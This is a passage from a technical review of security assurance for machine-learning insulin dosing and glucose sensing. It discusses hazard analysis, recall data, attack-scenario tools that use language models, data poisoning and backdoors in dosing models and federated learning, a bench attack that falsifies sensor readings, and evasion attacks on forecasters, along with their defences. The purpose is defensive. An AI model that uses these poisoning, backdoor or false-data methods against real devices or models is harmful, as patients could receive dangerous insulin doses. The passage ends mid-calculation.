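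With STPA-Sec, the analyst has to ask what false information could lead to each unsafe command. But the method does not estimate how often a scenario will occur, so a fault tree is better for questions such as how likely two sensors are to fail on the same night. STPA-Sec also depends on an accurate control structure. Mitra and colleagues argue that current methods neglect connected devices and their effects on the model, but they did not compare the methods on d-Nav to see which found more problems.

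### Evidence of harm from recalls and incident reports

STPA-Sec can identify a route to harm, but it does not show whether anyone has been harmed that way. Mitra and colleagues look for evidence of such harm in two FDA databases. One records recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or removes a device. The other, MAUDE, contains reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths, submitted by manufacturers, healthcare facilities and people who report voluntarily.

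Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports for machine-learning devices between 2015 and 2024. About 92% concerned malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Of the reported problems, 60.7% involved poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negative results. The largest named category was poor image quality, with 421 reports, so the total is more relevant to scanners than to insulin dosing.

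Individual records are more useful for d-Nav. A recall affected 126,271 units of the Dario glucose monitoring system because some versions of its Android app could log the same reading twice. In another report, a Dario user had inconsistent, high readings that did not match other meters or hospital measurements. An attacker might introduce the same kind of bad data that these accidental faults did. If investigators can establish what happened to the patient afterwards, such reports can support the second half of the d-Nav chain, from false reading to harm.

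To combine many reports, Mitra and colleagues use Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), which applies the same view of accidents to events that have already happened. The analyst matches each part of a report to a loop in the control structure, then identifies which safety constraint failed. They have analysed over 10,000 reports on surgical robots this way. The analysis can also include reports on older products without a trained model, provided the products do the same job, because an insulin overdose affects the body in the same way whatever software recommended it.

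Attacks are rarely identifiable from the records, partly because reports can include only what their writers noticed. A patient who becomes unwell overnight after an altered reading may blame the meal, the meter or themselves. MAUDE's category for "high readings" would fit both altered and faulty readings. Telling them apart would require message logs, which the patient is unlikely to have. The second most common entry in Mitra and colleagues' table of problems is "not available", with 295 reports.

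Security problems appear in the recall database, but usually as weaknesses found before any attacker was known to have used them. Mitra and colleagues cite a recall of more than 64,000 insulin pumps, issued because an unauthorised person nearby might be able to connect and change the settings. The recall shows that the manufacturer took the risk seriously, but not that anyone was attacked. A safety case should therefore not treat the absence of reported attacks as evidence that attacks are rare.

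### How exposed are other devices?

Mitra and colleagues report that 11 of 15 machine-learning devices were susceptible to false data injection, with possible consequences ranging from loss of vision to death. They based this finding on a comparison of public documents and did not test the devices. Elnawawy and colleagues describe the method in their earlier survey of 20 devices.

For each device, the researchers first looked for the type of model in FDA summaries and on the manufacturer's website. If they could not find it, they guessed it from published models that did the same job. They then searched for published attacks on that type of model and for known vulnerabilities in equipment that could connect to the device. Finally, they estimated the worst harm that a wrong output could cause.

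The 11 devices appear to be those for which the table cites a published weakness in a connected component. For the other four, it lists only general connections such as Bluetooth or the internet. At least seven of the 15 model types are guesses. Elnawawy and colleagues acknowledge that finding an attack on a type of model does not prove that a particular device is vulnerable to it. Their 2024 survey found no known weakness in d-Nav's sensors, while the 2025 table cites weaknesses in Android.

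The survey gives better evidence of how an attacker might get in than of how many devices are vulnerable. For example, IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. Elnawawy and colleagues found no known weakness in its camera, but the camera came with a computer running Windows 7, which had known vulnerabilities, and the vendor had decided not to patch at least one of them. The developers had assessed the security of the IDx-DR software but not the camera. The survey's figure of 11 in 15 is not a reliable estimate for the more than 1,000 devices on the FDA's list, because the researchers did not choose the 15 at random. Five of them manage diabetes, while most of the devices on the list are for radiology.

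Mitra and colleagues also read the public summaries that manufacturers write for the FDA. As of April 2025, the summaries for over 65% of the devices either gave no information about how the manufacturer had assessed security or described a method the researchers considered inadequate. No summary mentioned a security assessment until 2014, and mentions have become more common since.

This figure measures disclosure more than security. A manufacturer may have given FDA a thorough assessment that its public summary does not mention, and many of the devices reached the market before the 2023 law on cyber devices. The figure also combines summaries that omit security with those that address it inadequately, and adequacy is a matter of judgement. According to Elnawawy and colleagues, Hygieia followed FDA's cybersecurity guidance for d-Nav, but an outsider cannot tell from this whether the company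 considered a vulnerable home router.

### Automating the search

Analysing each device by hand is slow, so the same research group has built tools for it. One of them, MedAIScout, extracts a device's purpose, model type and data from a description. If the description leaves out the model type, the tool infers it from similar devices. It then searches the research literature for attacks on the device's model and uses a language model to separate attacks on training data from attacks on a device in use.

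Mitra and colleagues tried MedAIScout on five FDA-authorised devices and found relevant vulnerabilities for four. For the One Drop glucose monitoring system, the tool retrieved a paper about altering mealtime readings sent by radio on a similar system. The result is useful, but five devices is a small test, and a "vulnerability" here means an attack on a comparable model. The test also does not show how many relevant papers the tool missed.

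SAM covers the rest of the system. It gives the analyst a template for the control structure and questionnaires about each connected component, then searches a public database of known vulnerabilities. A language model uses the results to write an attack scenario. The analyst still has to choose the hazards and the unsafe control actions.

Searching for vulnerability records is easier than filtering them. SAM returned 593 records for d-Nav's Wi-Fi link, and most of these probably concern equipment that any given patient does not own. A successor, SAMD, also filters the records, using a language model. In *SAMD*, Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on five devices, including d-Nav and IDx-DR. They estimate that a person would take 5.5 hours to find and describe the attacks on IDx-DR, while SAMD took about three minutes.

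The filter produced many false alarms. It selected nine records as relevant to d-Nav, and the researchers confirmed four. Across all five devices, they confirmed 36 of 57. They also checked 22 of the 108 records that the filter had rejected and found no mistakes, but at 95% confidence, up to 12 of the 108 could still be relevant.

SAMD's headline accuracy of 95.3% is for the scenarios it generated from the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities. This figure averages the five devices' scores, so the single scenario for one device counts as much as the 17 for IDx-DR, where accuracy was only 76.5%. Weighting every scenario equally gives an accuracy of about 89% (32 of 36). Two other language models checked whether each scenario was consistent with the device and the vulnerability, which does not establish that the attack would work.

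SAM's scenario for d-Nav shows why an expert needs to read the output. The language model, Llama 3, included a "model inversion attack" that was supposed to make the software recommend the wrong dose. Model inversion reveals private information and does not change a dose. The attack would not need it, because the false meter reading is enough to cause a wrong recommendation. The researchers nevertheless scored 90% of Llama 3's steps for d-Nav as correct. A mistake like this could lead a manufacturer to spend money protecting the model's private information while leaving the meter's readings unauthenticated.

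Newer language models may make fewer such mistakes than Llama 3 or GPT-4o, which wrote SAMD's scenarios, but their scenarios would still need checking. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review. The reviewer needs to know whether the attack is technically possible, whether the false reading would change the dose, and whether that change would hurt this kind of patient. Few people can answer all three questions, so a security engineer and a diabetes clinician may need to review the scenario together.

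A manufacturer can use the scenarios that survive this review to add causes to its hazard analysis, but should not claim from them that the list of causes is complete. SAMD looks only at the ten most recent records for each technology, and only at technologies named in the documents it receives. The public documents for d-Nav did not mention firmware, the built-in software that runs devices such as glucose meters. SAMD therefore did not search for firmware weaknesses, even though one could falsify a reading before it left the meter.

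## Poisoned training data in models that set doses

Data poisoning means altering training or update data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly. A falsified glucose reading can immediately cause a wrong dose, and if a manufacturer later trains a model on that reading, it can also affect people who never used the compromised meter. The attacker doesn't need access to the finished device, and the device's software may run without errors while recommending the wrong dose.

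### How false records change a dose

Training adjusts a model's internal values until its outputs match the recorded examples as closely as possible. When the output is a number, such as a dose, the mismatch is usually measured by squared error, so the best-fitting output for patients with the same inputs is the average of their recorded doses.

Suppose 95 genuine records for one kind of patient show a dinner dose of 10 units, and someone adds five false records of 30 units. The model would learn to recommend

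(95 × 10 + 5 × 30) / 100 = 11 units

The same five records do far more damage to a rare kind of patient with only ten genuine records:

(10 × 10 + 5 × 30) / 15 ≈ 16.7 units

A low overall share of false records is therefore little comfort to patients whom the data barely cover.

An attacker who spreads false records throughout the training data makes the model worse for almost everyone. In a backdoor attack, the false records pair a rare input pattern, the trigger, with a wrong answer, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares the two kinds of attack on images and reports that a backdoored model may keep its accuracy on tests that don't contain the trigger.

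For an insulin controller, the trigger might be an odd sequence of glucose readings. The attacker would then have to get that sequence into the device, and authenticating the sensor would make this harder. But a trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, such as a particular combination of age and weight, in which case the attacker doesn't have to do anything after training.

### Four ways into the model

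Developers often assemble the original dataset from many contributors. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) regard staff with routine access, such as research coordinators, as the most feasible attackers because they need no special privileges. An outsider could also alter the data in the cloud service where the manufacturer trains the model. Chase and colleagues point out that every deployed device would then have the changed behaviour.

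A patient's own data, used for personalisation, would normally affect only that patient, but a few nights of false readings may be enough to change the doses. A continuous glucose monitor that reports every five minutes produces 4,032 readings in two weeks. If it read falsely high for the same three hours on seven of those nights, only 252 readings (about 6%) would be wrong, but they would be half of the readings for those hours. The controller could learn to give more insulin at that time of night, and keep doing so after the readings became accurate. A faulty sensor could have the same effect without an attacker.

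In federated learning, hospitals keep their patients' records and send only model updates, which are pooled into a shared model. This protects privacy, but whoever combines the updates cannot inspect the records behind them. *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data* (2024) distinguishes sites that train on false records from sites that manipulate the updates directly. In *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), Pan, Zhang and colleagues lowered a shared model's accuracy to a level they had chosen in advance, slowly enough to be inconspicuous.

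*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports results for a backdoor in a shared model that classifies text. Accuracy on clean tests was 66.0% without the attack and 65.9% with it, yet the trigger worked 99.5% of the time. One defence cut the trigger's success rate to 23%, but accuracy on clean tests fell to 59%. When the same defence was used on an image model, that attack succeeded 10% of the time, but a different attack succeeded 95% of the time.

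A manufacturer may also obtain a trained model from a supplier. *BACKDOORL* (2021), which tested backdoors in competitive games, considers a customer whose outside developer can alter the training process at will. The customer can check the program for suspicious code but cannot find a backdoor hidden in a neural network's learned values.

### The warfarin experiments

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) measured how poisoning affects predicted doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin can cause bleeding, and too little can allow clots to form. The researchers predicted patients' weekly doses from personal details, genetic data and other medicines. They used linear regression, which multiplies each input by a learned number and adds up the results. They took 1,400 records from a dataset of 5,700 patients and trained the model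 on a third of those records. They then added false records whose values a computer had chosen to do as much damage as possible while staying within the normal range.

The table shows how much the predicted dose changed when a fifth of the training data was false, which would mean adding about 120 false records to 470 genuine ones. LASSO and ridge are two common versions of linear regression.

| Share of patients | Change with LASSO | Change with ridge |
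|---|---|---|
| 90% | At least 37% | At least 32% |
| 75% | At least 93% | At least 88% |
| 50% | At least 139% | At least 151% |
| 25% | At least 224% | At least 274% |
| 10% | At least 359% | At least 460% |

With 8% false data (about 40 records), half of the patients still had their dose changed by at least 75%. Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much, because the attack on the warfarin models did at least as much damage when the researchers computed the false records from a substitute dataset.

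The published figures give the size of each change but not its direction. A cut of more than 100% would make the dose negative, which even a basic check would reject, so the largest changes that could reach a patient are overdoses. A 139% increase would take a patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. Only a tenth of patients were originally on more than 52.5 mg, so a doctor might question a dose that high. The same percentage increase would take a patient from 15.5 mg to 37 mg, which is an ordinary dose for many other people. A check on whether the dose looks normal therefore gives the least protection to patients who need unusually little of a drug.

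Jagielski and colleagues also proposed a defence called TRIM. It fits a model to part of the data, keeps the records the model predicts best and refits to those, repeating until the selection stops changing. With TRIM, average squared error stayed within 1% of the unpoisoned model's. Established methods for handling outliers were unreliable, and one, Huber regression, sometimes did worse than no defence.

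TRIM needs an estimate of how much of the data is false, which a real developer would not have. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) showed in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* that an estimate that is too low leaves false records in place, while one that is too high removes genuine records. Their version, iTrim, tries several estimates and stops where removing more records no longer sharply reduces the training error.

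The test used warfarin data from 59 contributors, each of whom had supplied 1.7% on average. Adding 2% false data, about one contributor's share, reduced the number of patients whose predicted dose was acceptable (within 20% of their true dose) by a median of 21% across seven kinds of model. The reduction was 11% for a neural network, although its predictions were less accurate to begin with. The defence, iTrim, brought the median reduction to zero.

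Huber regression also withstood this attack almost completely, even though it had failed in the earlier experiments, because the false records were more conspicuous. Müller and colleagues used false records with doses at the far end of the allowed range, while those of Jagielski and colleagues resembled genuine data. A defence that works against one attack may therefore offer little protection against another.

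In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) created false training records that do somewhat less damage but look more like real ones. They tested linear models and neural networks on four datasets, none of them about dosing. TRIM, Huber regression and a third defence protected poorly, and against the least conspicuous attacks most defences did more harm than good. Their own defence, BayesClean, rejects records that lie too far from the model's prediction, given its uncertainty. It did better than most defences when more than 20% to 30% of the data was false.

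Poisoned records that are hard to notice each do less damage, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding more may take little extra effort when the data come from sensors, because a few suppliers make most of the equipment and one vulnerability can affect many devices. Most glucose sensors also come from a few suppliers, and one vulnerability can affect many of them.

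### Thin evidence on insulin controllers

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that poisons the training data of a glucose predictor or insulin-dosing policy. Recent security studies of glucose models, including *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025) and *ROAST* (2026), instead falsify the readings a model receives after training.

The closest experiments are on controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *SleeperNets* (2024) describes backdoors in controllers for robot navigation, driving, video games and share trading. The poisoned controllers could still perform their intended task almost optimally, so they appeared properly trained. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a backdoor on a physical robot when the attacker could change only part of what the controller observed. An attacker might face a similar limit with an insulin controller, because someone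 who can falsify glucose readings may be unable to change the pump's record of past doses. The robot result suggests that this limit would not necessarily prevent a backdoor, but it provides no estimate of the risk to a patient.

Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model, whatever the size of the dataset. Much of their evidence comes from medical images and language models. None of their eight hypothetical attack scenarios involves a dosing controller.

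Their conclusion seems to conflict with the warfarin results, where a larger share of false data did more damage. The results probably differ because false data meant to degrade a model generally must outweigh the genuine records, while a trigger appears in almost no genuine records. The same reasoning applies to rare conditions, which have few genuine records. The glucose network described earlier had only about 250 low readings among some 230,000 entries. Altering 100 of them would affect 0.04% of the dataset but 40% of the readings from which the network could learn about hypoglycaemia.

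### From the model to the patient

A network that learns to forecast glucose too high will tend to cause insulin overdoses, and one that learns to forecast it too low will tend to cause underdoses. Poisoning that degrades the network's accuracy in general can cause overdoses in some patients and underdoses in others. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the direction of the error and uses the trigger to select which patients it affects.

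Ordinary validation would probably reveal a severe overall loss of accuracy if the test data were clean. In the 2020 warfarin experiment, the median error rose from 8.49 to 11.07. But a developer who had seen only the poisoned model would not know that 8.49 was achievable, and would have to compare 11.07 with published results for similar patients. If the developer had set aside part of the same poisoned dataset for testing, as is common, some of the test answers would also be wrong, and the poisoned model could score better by reproducing them.

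Errors confined to one small group would be harder to detect because they would have little effect on the average error. The glucose network's average error was a poor measure of its accuracy on low readings for the same reason. Calculating the error separately for each group would help only if the developer had enough trustworthy records for each one.

### Why complete data and passed tests are not enough

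Checks that data are complete and balanced, like those in the glucose network's safety case, count what the dataset contains, and poisoning can leave every count unchanged. Suppose a dataset has 50 patients who need 20 units a day and 50 who need 40, and someone swaps the doses between the groups. Each group still has 50 patients, and the average dose and the full list of doses are the same. Every patient is now paired with the wrong dose, but the developer may be unable to discover this without comparing the dataset with an outside source, such as pump logs or clinical notes.

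Testing has a different limit. For any finite list of test inputs, a model could give the right answer to every one and a dangerous answer to an input that is not on the list. More tests reduce the risk only if they have some chance of including the trigger. If it appears in a fraction p of ordinary inputs, the probability that N random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

A million tests would have about a 90% chance of missing a trigger that appears once in 10 million inputs. An attacker can choose a far rarer pattern and supply it when needed. Formal verification would help only if it covered the region of inputs containing the trigger.

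### Claims for the combined case

In a combined assurance case, the security team's work on training data has to support a safety claim, such as that altered data do not lead to an unsafe dose. That claim depends on several others.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows where every record came from | Signed transfers, with contributor, device and date | An authentic contributor may send false data |
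| Recorded doses and outcomes are true | Comparison of selected records with pump logs or clinical notes | The logs may be wrong too, and an audit may miss a few changes |
| Only authorised people can change the data or model | Permission records, change logs, attempts by hired testers | An authorised insider can still make changes |
| The reference set is clean | Separate collection, staff and storage | It may be small and lack the trigger |
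| Training resists false records | Errors for each patient group after testers plant false records | A less conspicuous attack may succeed |
| Each update behaves acceptably | Old and new doses for fixed high-risk cases | Untested inputs may behave differently |

An audit of recorded values is much more effective if it concentrates on the records that matter most to safety. In the earlier example of 100 altered readings among 230,000, a random check of 1,000 readings would have about a 65% chance of missing every altered one. All the alterations were among the 250 low readings, so a random check of just ten of those would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. Checking only low readings would miss alterations elsewhere, so a sensible audit would combine targeted checks with random checks of all the readings.

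The evidence for using a small trusted dataset to defend against poisoning is fairly encouraging. In the 2026 experiments by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, a defence that relied on one did well on most of the linear models, but poorly on house prices. The manufacturer of a dosing model could collect such a dataset under supervision and check the sensor against laboratory glucose measurements.

Outlier-resistant training needs more caution because it can conflict with safety. The records that fit a model worst may be false, or they may belong to real patients who need unusual doses. Discarding them could reduce the model's average error but make it more dangerous for those patients. The security team should give the safety team a list of the discarded records, and a clinician should review them before training continues.

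After an update, the manufacturer could also compare the new model with earlier versions or with models from other suppliers. Abtahi and colleagues propose having clinicians investigate cases where the models disagree, but describe the approach as unvalidated. The comparison would not help if all the models had learned from the same poisoned data.

A manufacturer that buys a model needs separate evidence for these claims. Chase and colleagues suggest using the purchasing controls in ISO 13485 to set security requirements for cloud suppliers and to require notice of changes. A manufacturer could put similar terms in a contract for a trained model and ask for records of its training data. If the supplier refuses, there is no evidence for the provenance claim, and the model passing the manufacturer's tests does not provide any. The assurance case would then have to rely on a dose limit that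 works even if the model is compromised.

Provenance records also help after a manufacturer discovers an attack. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that detection commonly takes 6 to 12 months, during which the manufacturer might release several updates. If it has kept the contributor's name with every record and a list of the data behind each model version, it can identify the affected devices and retrain without the suspect data. Removing an average contributor's records would shrink the warfarin dataset by less than 2%. Without provenance records, the manufacturer might have to discard the whole dataset.

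## False glucose readings from a faulty sensor, a bench attack and an evasion attack

A controller trained on clean data can still give the wrong dose if a manufacturing fault or an attacker causes it to receive false readings in use. Deliberately replacing or altering the readings is called false data injection. An evasion attack is a special case of this in which the attacker picks plausible values that make a trained model err.

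The evidence on faults comes from injured patients. Attacks have been studied on a laboratory bench and with recorded data, but Elnawawy and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system.

### A recall over false low readings

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus continuous glucose monitors because internal tests found that some could read too low. The company traced the fault to one of several production lines, which made about 3 million of the sensors distributed in the United States. Abbott estimated that half of these had already expired or been used. Worldwide, it had received reports of 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths "potentially associated" with the fault. Of these, 57 events and no deaths were in the United States.

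ACP's *Alert on continuous glucose monitors* (2025) dates these counts to 14 November. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths as of 7 January 2026. FDA placed the recall in its most serious class the following month. Some of the additional reports may describe older injuries that people linked to their sensor only after the announcement, so the increase does not show that the sensors were still causing harm.

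The counts are also a poor measure of how dangerous a faulty sensor was. If Americans had used 1.5 million sensors from the line, 57 events would be about one per 26,000. But many of those sensors may have worked properly, some injuries probably went unreported, and some reported injuries may have had other causes.

According to the FDA, a false low reading can lead people to eat too much carbohydrate or to skip or delay insulin. If a wearer's glucose is 240 mg/dL but the sensor shows 110, the wearer sees no need for extra insulin, and a high-glucose alarm does not sound. The FDA advises users to look at trends and several readings in a row, which helps with one odd reading but not with a sensor that always reads low. The FDA and Abbott also recommend a fingerstick test when the readings do not match the wearer's symptoms, but a wearer who feels well has little reason to do one, especially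 since the sensor is meant to replace most fingersticks.

FDA describes harm from the wearer's own decisions, but an automated system could also act on a false reading. *From Prediction to Practice* (2026) notes that the Control-IQ controller, for example, can suspend insulin when it predicts low glucose. A false low reading could stop the insulin while the wearer slept. FDA's notice includes instructions for people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device, so some of the affected sensors may have been guiding pumps. The notice does not give the number of injuries that involved a pump.

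Sensors can also read falsely high, which is more immediately dangerous. An earlier Libre 3 recall concerned such readings, which could cause severe hypoglycaemia, according to FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring CGM Sensor Recall*. Epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024) reported two injuries and no deaths. An analyst using STPA-Sec would classify the unsafe control action in this recall as giving insulin the patient does not need, and in the later recall as withholding insulin the patient needs.

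### A real sensor and a simulated patient

Nobody could ethically test an attack like this on a person. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, instead connected a commercial glucose sensor to a simulated patient. Their rig repeats four steps every minute:

1. A version of the UVA/Padova simulator calculates the virtual patient's glucose.
2. Two pumps mix glucose solution with a salt solution to match that value, and the mixture flows past the sensor.
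3. The sensor's reading goes through a smartphone to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller.
4. OpenAPS calculates a dose, and the simulator works out its effect on the patient.

The simulator stores the patient's true glucose separately from the sensor reading. A false reading can therefore change the dose, but the patient's body still responds according to its true state. The sensor takes about 2.4 minutes to register a new mixture, which the team considers acceptable because real sensors also lag.

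Bird and colleagues first checked that the parts worked. Their real-time simulator differed from the standard version by less than 1 mg/dL on average. In a simulation of a 75-gram meal, OpenAPS kept glucose in range 87.2% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the simulator's own controller, and glucose never went low with either.

The attack replaced the readings stored on the sensor with higher ones for part of the run. Average sensor error rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, with three replicates of each condition. OpenAPS responded with more insulin than in the normal runs, including a spike about 100 minutes in. Bird and colleagues warn that such an attack could be life-threatening if undetected, but the injury is inferred from the larger dose they demonstrated.

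OpenAPS calculates doses with predefined equations and contains no trained model. In this experiment, it did what its designers intended with the readings it received. A manufacturer could replace every neural network in its device with conventional software and still have this hazard.

The average error also understates the attack. Bird and colleagues cite 20% as a clinical limit for average sensor error and treat the low error in their normal runs as a sign that the rig works. The attacked sensor was within the same limit. Suppose, for illustration, that the false readings made up a quarter of the run and the rest had the normal 3.6% error. The false readings would then have to be wrong by

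(18.8 − 0.75 × 3.6) / 0.25 ≈ 64%

to produce the overall average. At a true glucose of 100 mg/dL, the controller would see 164.

Sensors often shut themselves down when their readings look wrong or change too quickly, but this one kept working. The attack sometimes lapsed, and the displayed glucose then dropped suddenly to its true value. A controller that checked for jumps might have detected these drops, though a more reliable attack would not have produced them.

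The experiment used one virtual adult and one 60-gram meal. Repeating it three times shows that the rig gives consistent results, but not how the attack would affect a child or someone more sensitive to insulin. The pump was also simulated, so the experiment did not test any protections in a real pump. OpenAPS may also be easy to attack, since *GlucOS* (2024) reports that no open-source insulin system had security mechanisms at the time. A commercial controller might have limited the dose or rejected the readings.

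Bird and colleagues told the sensor's manufacturer about the vulnerability. They also point out that someone could adapt the attack to lower the readings, which would create the same hazard that led to the 2025 recall. The rig might therefore also be useful to a safety team. A controller would respond the same way to the same false readings whatever caused them, so the team could use those readings in two reports, labelling the cause "manufacturing fault" in one and "attack" in the other. However, the rig cannot reproduce a sensor that overheats, comes off the skin or reads low because the wearer is lying on it.

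### Misleading a glucose forecaster

Elnawawy and colleagues carried out an evasion attack on a neural network that forecasts glucose. They based their scenario on DreaMed Advisor Pro, an FDA-authorised app that recommends insulin doses. The app's model is confidential, so they used a published network designed for sequences of data. Its average error before the attack was about 18 mg/dL. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, each with about 10,000 readings for training and 2,500 for testing.

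The attacker in this study can change glucose readings on their way to the app. They can see the patient's meals and insulin doses but cannot alter them, and they do not know the network's structure or training data. A search program looked for readings that would push the forecast into the high range. It could choose values from 125 to 499 mg/dL when the patient was fasting and from 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal. The program ranked candidates by their effect on the model's output, so a real attacker would need to query the model or a close copy.

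The attack succeeded when the network forecast high glucose for someone whose glucose was normal or low. The success rate varied widely between patients:

| True glucose | Setting | Hardest patient to attack | Easiest patient to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

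These rates don't show how much of the vulnerability comes from the neural network, because the altered readings were themselves high, and a good forecaster should usually forecast high glucose after high readings. False high readings also misled OpenAPS, which used no neural network. The researchers could have measured the network's contribution by giving the same readings to a very simple forecaster, such as one that repeats the last value. If both were wrong by the same amount, the network would not be the source of the vulnerability.

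The fasting results are also weak evidence of danger to a patient. Any fasting forecast above 125 mg/dL counted as high, although 125 is well within the usual target range of 70 to 180. An attack that moved a forecast from 115 to 126 would count as a success but might not change the dose. The after-meal results are more informative because the threshold was 180. Elnawawy and colleagues describe a potentially fatal overdose, but they did not calculate doses or simulate the effect on a patient for either set of results.

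Attacks that need only small changes are a problem more specific to trained models. *ROAST* includes some in which the attacker knows the whole forecasting network and can change a reading by no more than 20 mg/dL. An ordinary sensor error of 12% is about that large when glucose is 170 mg/dL, so a check on individual readings could not reject the false values without also rejecting many genuine ones. It would help to prove a limit on how far such changes can move the forecast, but the glucose network's safety case had no such proof.

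### Training a detector on the harder targets

The same research group has tried to catch altered readings before they reach the forecaster. It uses anomaly detectors, separate programs that learn what ordinary data look like and flag data that look different. Two common measures of a detector's performance are recall, the share of altered readings it flags, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

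A detector works badly for patients whose glucose is often high, because a false high reading looks normal for them. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, a detector trained on data from 12 people with type 1 diabetes missed many more of the altered readings for a patient with frequent abnormal glucose than for one whose glucose was usually normal. The patients who have the most trouble controlling their glucose could therefore get the least protection.

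The researchers' solution was to train the detector only on patients who were hard to attack. They gave each moment of an attack a risk score:

R = S × (forecast without the attack − forecast with the attack)²

S is a severity weight, which is 32 when the attack turns a normal forecast into a high one and 64 when it turns a low forecast into a high one. Changing a forecast from 90 to 210 therefore scores 32 × 120² = 460,800, and changing one from 60 to 210 scores 64 × 150² = 1,440,000.

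The researchers chose the weights without a clinician and acknowledge that this could make the risk profiles wrong. They gave a weight of only 2 to turning a normal forecast into a low one. Giving priority to overdoses makes sense, but the 2025 recall was over false low readings, and seven deaths were reported in connection with it. A team that also wanted to detect false lows would need to reconsider that weight.

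Grouping patients by the pattern of their scores separated three who were harder to attack from nine who were easier. Training on those three instead of all 12 raised the recall of a k-nearest neighbours detector, which compares new data with the most similar training examples, by 27.5% but lowered its precision by 5%. For a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal data, recall rose by 16.8% and precision by 7.5%. MAD-GAN, a neural-network detector, caught every altered reading with either training set. Randomly chosen groups of three did not match these results, so the improvement did not come simply from using fewer patients.

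That study used one attack method and one dataset. *ROAST* covers four attack methods and five detectors, and adds hospital data for predicting death and sepsis. It also adds altered readings from the harder-to-attack patients to the detector's training data, which is meant to stop the detector from flagging everything slightly unusual as an attack.

Averaged over all these tests, recall for the easier-to-attack patients rose from 0.65 to 0.71. It was 0.72 for the others, so excluding the easier targets from the training data did not leave them less protected on average. But the detectors still missed almost three in ten altered inputs. Recall rose by an average of 16.2% against the attack that did not use knowledge of the forecasting network, but by only 3.93% against the simplest attack that did. Against a stronger attack that used this knowledge, recall was 0.62, slightly worse than the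 0.65 achieved by training on all patients.

False alerts could cancel out some of the improvement. The new training method reduced the nearest-neighbour detector's precision from 0.60 to 0.39 against the simplest attack that used knowledge of the network. About six in ten of the detector's alerts were then false, even though the test contained many attacks.

### What each safeguard can catch

An anomaly detector is one of several ways to protect a controller from false readings. Plausibility checks reject values or changes that a body could not produce. Redundancy compares the reading with another measurement. Authentication confirms where a reading came from and that nobody has changed it.

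| Safeguard | Faulty sensor | Readings altered on the sensor | Readings altered on the way to the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility check | Catches impossible values and jumps, but misses a steady error | May catch jumps when the attack starts or lapses | May catch large jumps, but misses small changes |
| Fingerstick comparison | Catches a large error if the wearer does the test | Same | Same, unless the attacker can alter the fingerstick result too |
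| Authenticated messages | No help | No help, because the message really comes from the sensor | Catches the change if the app or controller verifies the message |
| Anomaly detector | May catch an unusual pattern | May catch an unusual pattern | Catches some attacks and misses others |

The attack in the rig changed readings on the sensor itself, so the sensor could add valid proof of origin to a false value and send it on. A security case that claimed only that "all messages are authenticated" would not cover this attack. The manufacturer would also have to control who can write to the sensor's memory. Authentication does address attacks that change readings in transit, as in the Elnawawy study, provided that the check takes place after the last point where someone could alter the data, so a check on a compromised phone may come too early.

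Redundancy can deal with both faults and attacks, but only if the second measurement is independent. Two Libre sensors from the faulty production line could both read low, and two sensors that send their data through the same compromised phone could both appear high. *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems* (2018) describes an earlier detection method that compares sensors with a few others known to be safe, and calls it restrictive to assume that safe sensors exist. For glucose, the closest thing to a known safe sensor is a fingerstick meter with its own screen, but the wearer uses it only occasionally. Tests at breakfast and bedtime would probably expose a sensor that read low for days, but could miss a two-hour attack at night.

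Plausibility checks are easy to add and worth having, although they catch only obvious errors. A limit of 40 mg/dL per five minutes, one of the thresholds tried on the glucose network, would reject a sudden change from 80 to 180 mg/dL. It would not detect a sensor that always read 50 mg/dL too low, because the differences between its readings would be normal.

A better check would test whether glucose is responding to insulin as expected. If a patient has received several extra units and the readings are still high two hours later, the sensor may be wrong. But this check depends on a model in which insulin lowers glucose, and a trained forecaster may have learned the opposite. *From Prediction to Practice* explains that controllers give more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a model trained on their records can associate more insulin with higher glucose. In its simulations, both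 neural and linear forecasters got the effect of background insulin backwards. A detector built on such a forecaster could treat high readings after a large dose as normal, even though a false-high attack would produce the same pattern.

### Three false alarms a day

A sensor that reports every five minutes produces 288 readings a day. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine readings, the wearer gets

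288 × 0.01 = 2.88

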